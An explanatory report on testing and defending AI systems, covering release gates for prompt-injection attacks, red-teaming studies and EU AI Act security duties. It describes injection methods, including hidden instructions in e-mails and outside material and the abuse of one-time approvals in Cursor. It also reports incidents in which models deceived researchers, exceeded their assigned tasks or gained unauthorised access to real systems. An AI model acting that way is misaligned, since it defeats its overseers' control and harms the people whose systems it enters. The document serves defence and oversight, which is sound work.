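Even a thorough evasion test can miss what real attackers do. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of other people. A test that only changes pixel brightness would not cover most of these attempts, so the company's own record of attempted fraud is a better source of test cases.

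### A release gate with 300 attacks

Suppose the company with the refund assistant sets a release gate, a test the product must pass before deployment. Testers send the assistant 300 e-mails containing injected instructions, and it passes if none triggers an improper refund.

If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

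(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that an attack of the kind it tested succeeds no more than about 1% of the time. An attacker who tries repeatedly can have a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

| True success rate per attack | Chance that the assistant passes the gate | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 independent tries |
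|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 95% |

The gate reliably stops an assistant that fails 3% of the time, but one that fails 0.5% of the time still has a 22% chance of passing. An attacker with 100 tries would succeed against that assistant about 39% of the time. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the company would need to run about 5,800 attacks without a success.

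All these figures assume that the attacks are independent and that the attacker's attempts resemble the tests, and neither assumption is safe. If the testers wrote 300 variations on ten basic ideas, and success depends only on the idea, they have effectively run ten tests. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

Real attackers can also see which wording the assistant refused and change it, so their chance of success may rise with each attempt. If it starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.05 percentage points each time, an attacker with 100 tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 39% if it stays at 0.5%. An attacker might also practise on a similar product and arrive with an attack that works the first time.

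If a company fixes each failure and reruns the same 300 attacks until none succeeds, the result shows only that its AI assistant resists those 300. The final test should use new attacks, preferably written by someone who did not develop the defence.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that current tests may underestimate what attackers can do with more time, resources or luck. Many companies therefore also need human red teams. An assistant that fails these tests is not ready for release, and even one that passes needs limits on the damage a successful attack could do.

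### Limits on queries and tools

A query limit slows down attackers who need many replies from a model. If an evasion attack takes 1,000 queries and each account may send 50 a day, an attacker with one account needs 20 days, but an attacker with 20 accounts needs only one. Hiding the model's confidence scores also makes evasion harder, but some attacks need only the final label. An attacker who trains a substitute model may need few queries to the real one. Vassilev and colleagues advise caution because determined attackers with enough resources can get around such limits.

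For agents, limits on tools matter more. OWASP's 2025 guidance, summarised in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, recommends giving tools only the privileges they need, filtering inputs and outputs, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, and testing regularly. The refund system could limit its tool's privileges with ordinary code that allows refunds only to the card used for the purchase and never above the purchase price. An injected instruction could still trigger an unjustified refund, but it could not send the money to a stranger.

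Human approval is less dependable. The paper compares seven AI development tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to other software. Cursor, a code editor, asks users before it runs a command, but attackers could hide instructions in text that the screen cut off. Users also grew tired of clicking and approved actions in batches. In another published attack on Cursor, the attacker could exploit a user's one-time approval of a configuration to run commands repeatedly. Software can reduce this risk by storing a hash of the approved configuration and asking again if it changes.

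The researchers rated the risk of each of the seven tools on a scale from low to high. These ratings are judgements based on published reports, and suppliers have since corrected some of the flaws.

Vassilev and colleagues describe designs that assume an injection will sometimes succeed. One uses several models with different permissions. In the refund system, the first model would read the e-mail but have no tools. It would fill in a form with an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. A second model would act on the form without seeing the e-mail or any other free text that could carry hidden instructions. An attacker could still make the first model enter a false reason, but a dishonest customer can give a false reason without any AI. The design also prevents the assistant from handling requests that do not fit the form.

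### Logs and monitoring

Siva Kumar and colleagues advise developers to identify the most important activities in an ML system and record them in a form that the security team's existing software can read. For the refund system, these would include each refund, each change to the assistant's instructions and each new model version. The developers should then carry out known attacks and check that they can trace the recorded events back to those attacks. Without this exercise, a company may discover only during a real attack that it did not record the e-mail that caused a refund.

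They also wanted security analysts to be able to share rules for detecting attacks on models. Analysts already share rules for detecting ordinary attacks in a common format called Sigma, which lets one company reuse a rule written at another.

Monitoring cannot reliably pick out individual adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr that detecting them is as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly. Patterns across queries are easier to detect. A client who submits hundreds of almost identical payments may be preparing an evasion attack, even if each payment looks normal on its own. An attacker with many accounts can spread the queries across them, so the company also has to look for similar queries from different clients.

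To notice poisoning aimed at a subgroup, the company has to compare predictions with later outcomes, such as the disputed gift-card purchases, so the warning may come weeks late.

### Responding to an attack and retraining

When security staff discover an attack, they first have to work out what it has affected and stop it from spreading. Siva Kumar and colleagues consider both difficult for machine learning because companies connect models closely to other systems. If the hypothetical insurer switches off the model that estimates repair costs, for example, the model that checks claims loses one of its inputs.

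A company can prepare to withdraw a compromised model by listing every system that uses its output and choosing a substitute, such as fixed rules, human review or an earlier version of the model. The earlier version may also be unsafe, since it may have been trained on the same poisoned data.

The next task is to find the cause. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, a technique that starts from a wrong prediction and traces it back to the training records that caused it. In the gift-card example, it could lead investigators from the disputed purchases to the false labels. It works only if somebody has noticed the attack and the company has kept the training data.

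After a poisoning attack, the company can remove the bad records and retrain the model, either from the beginning or from a copy saved before those records came in. Faster methods adjust the existing parameters to reduce the records' influence, but they offer weaker guarantees. With an evasion attack, there may be no bad records to remove, and retraining alone is unlikely to help much because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another. Siva Kumar and colleagues left open how a company can show that a repaired model performs as well as the old one without sharing its weakness. At a minimum, the company can add the attack to its automatic tests and run the repaired model through all its release checks.

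Routine retraining needs the same gate, because attackers have exploited systems that keep learning after release, as they did with the chatbot Tay. Some sent millions of e-mails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make it misclassify that family. A company can hold back new user data until someone has checked it, although a fraud detector will then take longer to learn about new kinds of fraud.

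Microsoft could suspend Tay because it controlled the service. A supplier whose model runs on customers' phones or machines may not be able to withdraw it as quickly, so it has to plan in advance how to deliver a repaired version.

MITRE has begun publishing what Cunningham and Dotter call Rapid Response Reports, which analyse major AI incidents soon after they happen. Its staff have also written exercises in which defenders use prompt injection against a company chatbot. Security teams can use these exercises to practise before an attack, although in May 2026 MITRE was still preparing to release the supporting code.

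### What do companies run in practice?

Most of the controls above are recommendations, and most of the measurements come from public repositories. These measurements show that pickle remained common, that developers had stopped updating most testing tools, and that few model repositories had signed commits in 2023. They do not show what happens inside companies, since a company might convert every downloaded model to Safetensors, sign it internally and maintain its own attack tests without leaving any public trace. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that stars and other activity on GitHub do not measure industrial use.

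*How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (2026) examines 969 open-source Python projects that use at least one of eight MLOps frameworks. It sorts their uses into phases such as data preparation, training, validation, deployment, governance and monitoring, but has no separate phase for security. If a project tested its model against attacks during validation, this classification would not distinguish that test from an accuracy test.

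Developers sometimes make security mistakes when they write their own protections. A study cited in *PickleFuzzer* found insecure code in 25% of projects with custom code for loading pickle files. This is a reason for a platform team to provide one tested loader instead of leaving each ML team to write its own.

Evidence from inside companies is limited, and much of it comes from small studies such as Mink and colleagues' interviews and IBM Research's tests of two agent products. The 16 companies that helped expand ATLAS evidently have staff who know about these attacks, but their participation does not show whether they test their own models.

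Detailed case studies from 2025 and 2026 of a company's own pipeline are hard to find. The most useful ones would report which checks run on each new version, how many releases they stop, how many of those are false alarms, and how much work the checks create. A company could publish a year's totals without describing any particular weakness.

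## What do red teams do, and does anyone act on their findings?

A red team attacks its own organisation's system, or a client's, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks on predictive models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. Siva Kumar, who found few companies with defences in his 2020 interviews, is a co-author.

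### From scoping to retest

Microsoft's team begins with the damage an attack could do and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, add a list of questions that a team should answer before, during and after a test. For the hypothetical assistant that reads customers' e-mails and issues refunds, a test along these lines could go as follows:

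1. The red team records which version it will test, which safeguards are switched on and which outcomes would be worst. Here the worst outcomes are a payment to a stranger and the disclosure of another customer's address.
2. It decides whom to imitate and gives itself only the access and resources that person would have. Anyone can send the assistant an e-mail, so the attacker is a stranger with an e-mail account.
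3. It works out what would have to go wrong. For a stranger to receive money, the model has to follow an instruction in an e-mail, and the refund tool has to accept a new card number.
4. It attacks by hand and with automated tools, and writes down the exact text it used and how often each attack succeeded.
5. It reports the weakness, the consequences and the steps to reproduce the attack, and the company names someone to repair the fault.
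6. The product team makes the repair. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks.
7. The red team repeats the original attack, tries variations and checks that the repair has not created a new weakness.

The count in step 4 matters for the retest because, as with the release gate, an attack that seldom worked before may fail several times in a row by chance, even if the repair did nothing.

One round of red teaming is rarely enough. Microsoft attacked and repaired its Phi-3 language models over several rounds, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders who work together continuously may do even better.

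The team also has to choose attacks that suit the system. Large models can often read instructions written in base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, but a small model that cannot read them does not need that test. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's parameters, and sometimes better. In one operation, the testers had to combine several steps to see how serious a problem was. They wrote prompts in a less common language to find out which internal functions a product had. They then hid instructions in outside material so that the model wrote a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

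### Testing for attacks and testing for harmful content

Companies use "red teaming" for two kinds of test. A security test looks for ways to steal data, take control of a system or make it act against its owner's interests. A content test looks for output that is illegal, offensive or dangerous to the user, and often involves no attacker. Microsoft's testers gave an image generator prompts for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating their gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the gender of the people by hand to see whether the model reproduced stereotypes. In other tests they played users in distress to see how a chatbot would answer someone who mentioned self-harm.

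In a security test of a video-processing product, the red team found an outdated component that let an attacker upload a specially made file and reach the company's internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that ordinary security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. When a prompt produces harmful content, the testers may not know how often it would do so, why it worked or whether everyone would consider the result harmful. They may need a specialist to judge medical or chemical answers.

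Prompt injection falls between the two. Its consequences can be as concrete as a stolen file, but its success varies from one try to the next and it can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Some attacks also aim to elicit harmful content. One model that Microsoft tested usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when testers put the same kind of request on an image.

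A company that says it has red-teamed a product may have done only one kind of test. A chatbot that never insults anyone can still leak a customer database, so a buyer needs to ask what the testers were trying to achieve.

### Seventeen interviews in China

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many of the team's findings led to repairs, and only one of their five case studies, the one on the video product, describes a repair. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) looks at what can happen to such findings. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming, including company employees, contractors and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience, and none had more than four years.

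The researchers attribute many of the problems to three tendencies in organisations. The first, which they call organisational resistance, occurs when a company opposes or delays a change that a finding calls for. A contractor described a test of weather-prediction software in which his team got into the system and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The team had also generated false disaster reports, which managers at first considered using for publicity. Once they understood what the team could do, the managers were furious and ordered it to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the contractor said, meaning the defenders. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture.

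Late testing makes such conflicts more likely. Eleven participants said that red teaming came after the software was built, and four placed it just before release, when changing the design is expensive. However, Ren and colleagues heard only the contractor's account. A client may have good reasons to halt a test that switches off sensors, and could still repair the flaw later.

Organisational inertia means that a red team finds little because the organisation discourages a thorough search, even though the product may be unsafe. A risk-management expert said a manager told testers to use their imagination and avoid attacks already described online, assuming the engineers had already fixed those. Without testing the known attacks, the team can't tell whether they were fixed, which is a particular problem for security because real attackers tend to prefer simple, familiar methods.

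The researchers use the term "organisational mediocracy" for a company accepting a finding but doing only enough to avoid trouble with regulators. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety. She thought that being the safest would make the product worse for customers, and that regulators were unlikely to single out a company that was not the worst.

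The study mainly concerns harmful content. All the participants had dealt with harmful AI output, and the researchers excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories because their work did not involve harm to users. Of the study's findings, the one about resistance applies most directly to security, since the weather-software case was a break-in. Another contractor, who described his job as simulating hackers, said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defenders should win.

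Inertia could affect any internal team that knows the defenders' methods too well. The evidence on mediocracy is harder to generalise because it comes largely from rules about content, such as lists of four to five thousand sensitive terms that a chatbot must not repeat. A company has its own financial reason to prevent theft, whatever regulators do. Seventeen interviews in one country also cannot show how common any of the three tendencies is.

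### Results that do not point to a repair

A willing company can also fail to act because it does not know what to change. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who built or evaluated products based on language models, in fields such as healthcare, law and education (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Seventeen of them had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

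Vague feedback was part of the trouble. One tester found a chatbot patronising, but its developers could not tell from this whether to change its instructions, persona or answer length. Precise scores could be just as unhelpful, because a product may combine a prompt, a model, a search tool and several settings, and a low score does not show which of them is responsible.

Some teams also had no plan for a bad result. One participant asked what would happen if only half of a product's answers were properly supported by its documents. The best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead the company to withdraw the product. Another participant said colleagues responded to problems found late in development by saying, "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

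These participants mostly evaluated quality rather than resistance to attack. The gap may be smaller for conventional security flaws, such as the outdated video component, because the finding identifies the part to replace. It is probably just as wide for prompt injection, since a team could try changing the prompt, adding a filter, choosing another model or restricting the tools.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect. Suppose the red team makes the refund assistant send money to a stranger's card in 20 of 50 attempts. The developers then try three changes separately, with these invented results:

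| Change | Attempts that sent money to a stranger |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 50 |
| Reworded instructions to the model | 17 of 50 |
| Filter on incoming e-mails | 6 of 50 |
| Refund tool accepts only the card used for the purchase | 0 of 50 |

The difference between 20 and 17 could easily be chance, so it does not show that the new wording helps. The filter helps, but 12% of the attacks still succeed. The restriction on the refund tool blocks the payment even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, and it gives the product team one specific fix to make. The team would have to count unjustified refunds to the original card separately.

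The researchers also advise teams to plan for evaluation while they design the product. For each component, the team should write down the most likely failure, how it would detect that failure and what it could adjust. It should also record what it changed and what happened, so that the next project can use what it learned. One participant's team linked every test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had not met.

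This advice comes from practices that participants described, and the researchers did not test whether it leads to more repairs. They recruited partly through professional networks, which may have favoured people who already took evaluation seriously. Companies that had given up on formal evaluation could be in a worse position than those in the study.

### Is red teaming security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues argue that "red teaming" covers so many different activities that the term alone should not reassure anyone. They examined six exercises described in public reports, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some had a specific goal, such as finding risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some companies tested once and others repeatedly.

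The choice of testers affected the findings. Members of the public and paid online workers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept reusing the kinds of attack that worked quickly. Experts generally had more time, and two of the reports mention six or seven months of testing before release. "No serious problems found" would therefore mean something quite different for each group.

The companies also had no common standard for reporting. They published examples of risky or harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises, including a full set of 38,961 attacks from one, and did not disclose the full cost of any. Readers often could not tell whether a company had adequately dealt with the risks it found. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting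 them much. They do not reject the practice, because every exercise uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues respond to some of the scepticism about red teaming. They offer a common format in which testers record the system, the person they imitated, the methods, the weakness and the consequences, using the names in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue where possible. They also defend leaving the goals partly open. A benchmark applies the same questions to every model, which makes comparison easy, but a red team can look for dangers that nobody has yet written a question about.

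The format addresses part of the criticism about reporting, but a company can use it internally and publish nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues list standardisation as an open question. They argue persuasively for open-ended testing as a way to discover new problems, but a customer who wants to know whether a product is safer than last year's version also needs repeated tests under fixed conditions.

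Ren and colleagues agree with the call for clear goals and follow-up but put more of the blame on the organisation. A better report form would not have helped the contractor whose client ordered them to stop testing. They want companies to start red teaming early in development, when product teams can still change the design easily, and to involve users in deciding what to test.

### Who can delay a release?

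Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, all of which found problems, but none led a company to withhold a model. The choice of cases may partly explain this, because a company that abandons a model has less reason to publish a report about testing it. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the testers' position also matters, because an internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders may recommend it but usually cannot enforce it.

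The people Ren and colleagues interviewed often had little standing in their organisations. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Either group seems unlikely to have been able to stop a launch that an executive wanted.

Somebody with more authority therefore has to decide. If that is the product owner, who also has a deadline to meet, the red team needs a direct way to reach the head of security or whoever else can object, because the product's own managers may soften a report that passes through them.

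If the red team had an unlimited veto and blocked a release after every successful attack, few products that give a language model untrusted text would reach customers. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise companies to assume that a model given such text can produce any output. A skilled team will therefore nearly always find an attack that works.

A more workable rule depends on what the attack achieves, and the company should agree on it before the test. For the refund assistant, it might decide that any payment to a stranger blocks the release, while a rude reply must be fixed by a deadline. Anyone who wants to release the product despite a blocking result would have to sign a statement accepting the risk. Agreeing on the rule in advance also keeps a team from measuring something and then finding that nobody will say what a bad score means.

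An outside company can sometimes delay a release too. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up told Ren and colleagues that early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put her team under great pressure. Apple could keep the app out of the store, even though her team could not overrule the product director. Some laws also give outside auditors a role.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

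In the clearest recent case of a company withholding a model after tests, OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026 that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar".

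*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. According to *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, the model also did worse than its predecessor on some safety measures, and OpenAI may still use the underlying model for further training.

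These tests measured alignment, which is whether a model keeps to its developers' and users' intentions. They did not measure adversarial robustness, which is how well a model withstands someone trying to manipulate it. An assistant could pass an alignment test because it never exceeds its instructions on its own initiative, yet still obey a command hidden in an e-mail. Customers therefore cannot tell from the decision how well GPT-6.1 Astra resisted prompt injection. They would need a separate result, ideally in the system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model's tests and limits.

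The case does answer one of Feffer and colleagues' doubts, since concerns from inside a company contributed to a decision not to release a model. But the circumstances were unusual, and the same concerns might have had less influence in a year with fewer incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and in the week before the announcement it had paused training of its most advanced models after further incidents.

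The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI has since adopted safety requirements that may delay other releases, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), but it has not announced a general halt.

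### Anthropic's response to its failed tests

Anthropic changed its practices after tests of its models caused harm. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Evaluators had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do, and a mistake in an outside tester's set-up gave them access to the internet. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents during tests of Google's and Meta's models. A red team that tests an agent therefore has to check the product's safeguards and, before it starts, confirm that its test environment is isolated.

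Anthropic had evidence of the incidents in its records well before anyone acted on it. According to a letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and eventually went through 141,000 test runs. Casar is a critic of the company, but he takes the dates from its reply to him. Automated testing can produce far more results than people will read, so a company also needs a way to pick out the runs in which something went badly wrong.

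In September, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us" that the models' misconduct could be so severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour. In one, the model receives a hacking puzzle that it cannot solve within the rules, and testers watch whether it stops or breaks the rules. The company still considers it difficult to identify the most worrying behaviour reliably before release.

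The August changes included new rules for outside testers and closer monitoring. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. This addresses the lack of time and staff that practitioners elsewhere complained about, but those engineers are no longer building features, and few companies could reassign that many. It is not yet known how much safer the change makes the models.

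Outside testers have also prompted improvements. Anthropic credits government testing bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom with having "materially improved the security of our systems". Their technical staff worked closely with the company's, which most outside red teams cannot expect. However, this is Anthropic's own judgement, and a company has reasons to speak well of government partners.

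On November 30, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models. It also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build better protections against theft of its models' parameters. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the measures and acknowledged "costly delays". He described the postponement as a precaution rather than a response to a particular risk, so it shows that a chief executive can slow a company down, but not that a red team's finding would have been enough.

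## Do laws and standards make companies secure their models?

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to name attacks on machine-learning models. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, but no company has to comply before December 2027. Other parts of the act already apply to the developers of the largest general-purpose models, and companies can follow several voluntary standards.

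### Poisoning and adversarial examples in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text, which treats accidents and attacks separately. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans. If it keeps learning after release, its developer must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The system must also resist unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its protection has to include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

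- poisoning of the training data
- poisoning of pre-trained components, such as a downloaded model with a backdoor
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks, which would cover membership inference
- flaws in the model

The article does not list prompt injection, but it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model err, a description that arguably covers injected instructions.

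The article requires an "appropriate" level of protection but sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so a company cannot tell from it how much protection is enough. Instead, it tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues compared the provisions with machine-learning research and found shortcomings in them. They hoped to inform the standards that will fill in the detail.

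Article 15 binds the provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Some high-risk systems are those with sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and some kinds of biometric identification. The others are products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI components that keep such products safe. Article 15 would probably not cover the detector in the gift-card example, because the act explicitly excludes fraud detection from its credit-scoring category. It would probably not cover an assistant that answers e-mails and issues refunds either.

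A company that buys a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties only if it changes the system substantially or gives it a new high-risk purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then requires the original provider to hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Providers also need written agreements with their own suppliers about information and technical access, although publishers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. Breaking these duties can now lead to a fine, so some buyers have a legal claim to evidence they would otherwise have to negotiate for.

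### What did the Omnibus change?

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It did not change the wording of Article 15. The EU said it delayed the duties because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready, so companies would have faced much higher costs.

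If a provider sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. Routine retraining changes a model's parameters but arguably not its design. If so, a recruitment model released in November 2027 could avoid Article 15 for years.

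The Omnibus also repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part. This spares companies from proving the same thing twice. It will do little to secure models if authorities accept declarations that deal with passwords and updates but hardly mention poisoning.

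The act's requirements will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by August 2028.

### Duties of the largest developers

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, they must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

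According to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, protection of a model should take into account accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, break-ins and circumvention of safety measures. Companies can respond by securing parameters, algorithms, servers and datasets. The recital mainly concerns what criminals could do with a powerful model after stealing it or removing its safeguards. A bank that builds a chatbot on such a model benefits somewhat from the provider's adversarial testing, but the rules do not make the provider responsible for the documents and tools the bank connects to the chatbot.

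Publishing a model's parameters does not release its developer from these duties. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that open-source exemptions from some documentation duties do not extend to models with systemic risk. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Providers submit their safety and security framework, model reports and incident reports to the European Commission through a confidential platform, so customers do not automatically see them.

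### The Commission's first requests for information

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later, and used it within the month. Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (August 26, 2026) that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia after several hacking incidents involving AI models.

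It is unclear how many of these companies had to answer questions about security. A Commission spokesman told Borak that the requests concerned safety, security and training. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests and gives the figure of more than 30 only for companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

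Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission wants evidence of the measures companies take to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asks what access companies give outside evaluators, how they follow up the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. A company that commissioned a red team and ignored its report would have to admit this or risk a fine for a misleading answer.

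The requests are not proof that anyone broke the law. Arab 48 reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October 2026. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) describes the Commission's plans for secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on providers' statements. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

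The Commission has few people for this work. Before its enforcement powers began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's employees worked on AI safety. A scientific panel of 60 experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency support them, but the office would still struggle to inspect many developers in depth at once.

### Rules about people and procedures

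Some rules govern how companies organise security, which is closer to the problems that interviews with practitioners revealed. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires providers of high-risk systems to run a documented quality management system. This must cover how they collect and label data, how often they test, what records they keep, and which managers and staff are responsible for each part. Small companies can apply these requirements in proportion to their size. The duties start on the same postponed dates as those in Article 15.

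A draft European standard, prEN 18286, turns Article 17 of the EU AI Act into requirements that an auditor can check. VDE, a German engineering association, says that a company's strategy should make top management responsible and define roles throughout the organisation. The law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that once the EU adopts the standard and cites it in its official journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

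The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI used it as the basis for a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, organisations are to include AI security in their staff training and adapt it to each role. Developers are to consider attacks such as poisoning and membership inference in their threat models, and to test systems before release. The code is the most directly relevant of the rules for the people who thought that evasion required access to the backend.

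ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI. To get a certificate, a company has to assign roles, make sure staff are competent and carry out internal audits, and an outside body then checks the system. The standard covers AI risks of all kinds and leaves the company to decide which ones matter and how to treat them. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a process for managing risk, but not that a particular model withstood an attack.

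New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Protecting a model's parameters from theft belongs in such a framework. The law does not set requirements for ordinary companies' fraud detectors and chatbots.

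| Rule | Status | Organisational duty | Attacks on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 17 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Named responsibilities for managers and staff | Poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding, with enforcement since August 2026 | Adversarial testing and incident reports | Mostly theft and circumvention of safeguards |
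| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Training by role, threat models and testing | Several named explicitly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Roles, competence and internal audits | Depends on the company's own risk assessment |
| RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Published framework and incident reports | Mainly wider safety, plus theft of parameters |

### Does compliance change what people do?

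One argument for compulsory rules is that some of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had encountered security only in training that an employer or client required. A law that required training on attacks against models would reach people whom blogs and research papers do not. It would also help a modelling team justify the time to a manager who would rather spend it on a new feature.

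However, the training those people received did not cover attacks on models. The EU's AI Act used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty: companies now only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU argued that the stricter duty burdened small companies and did not suit every kind of business. A general course on using AI would probably satisfy either version.

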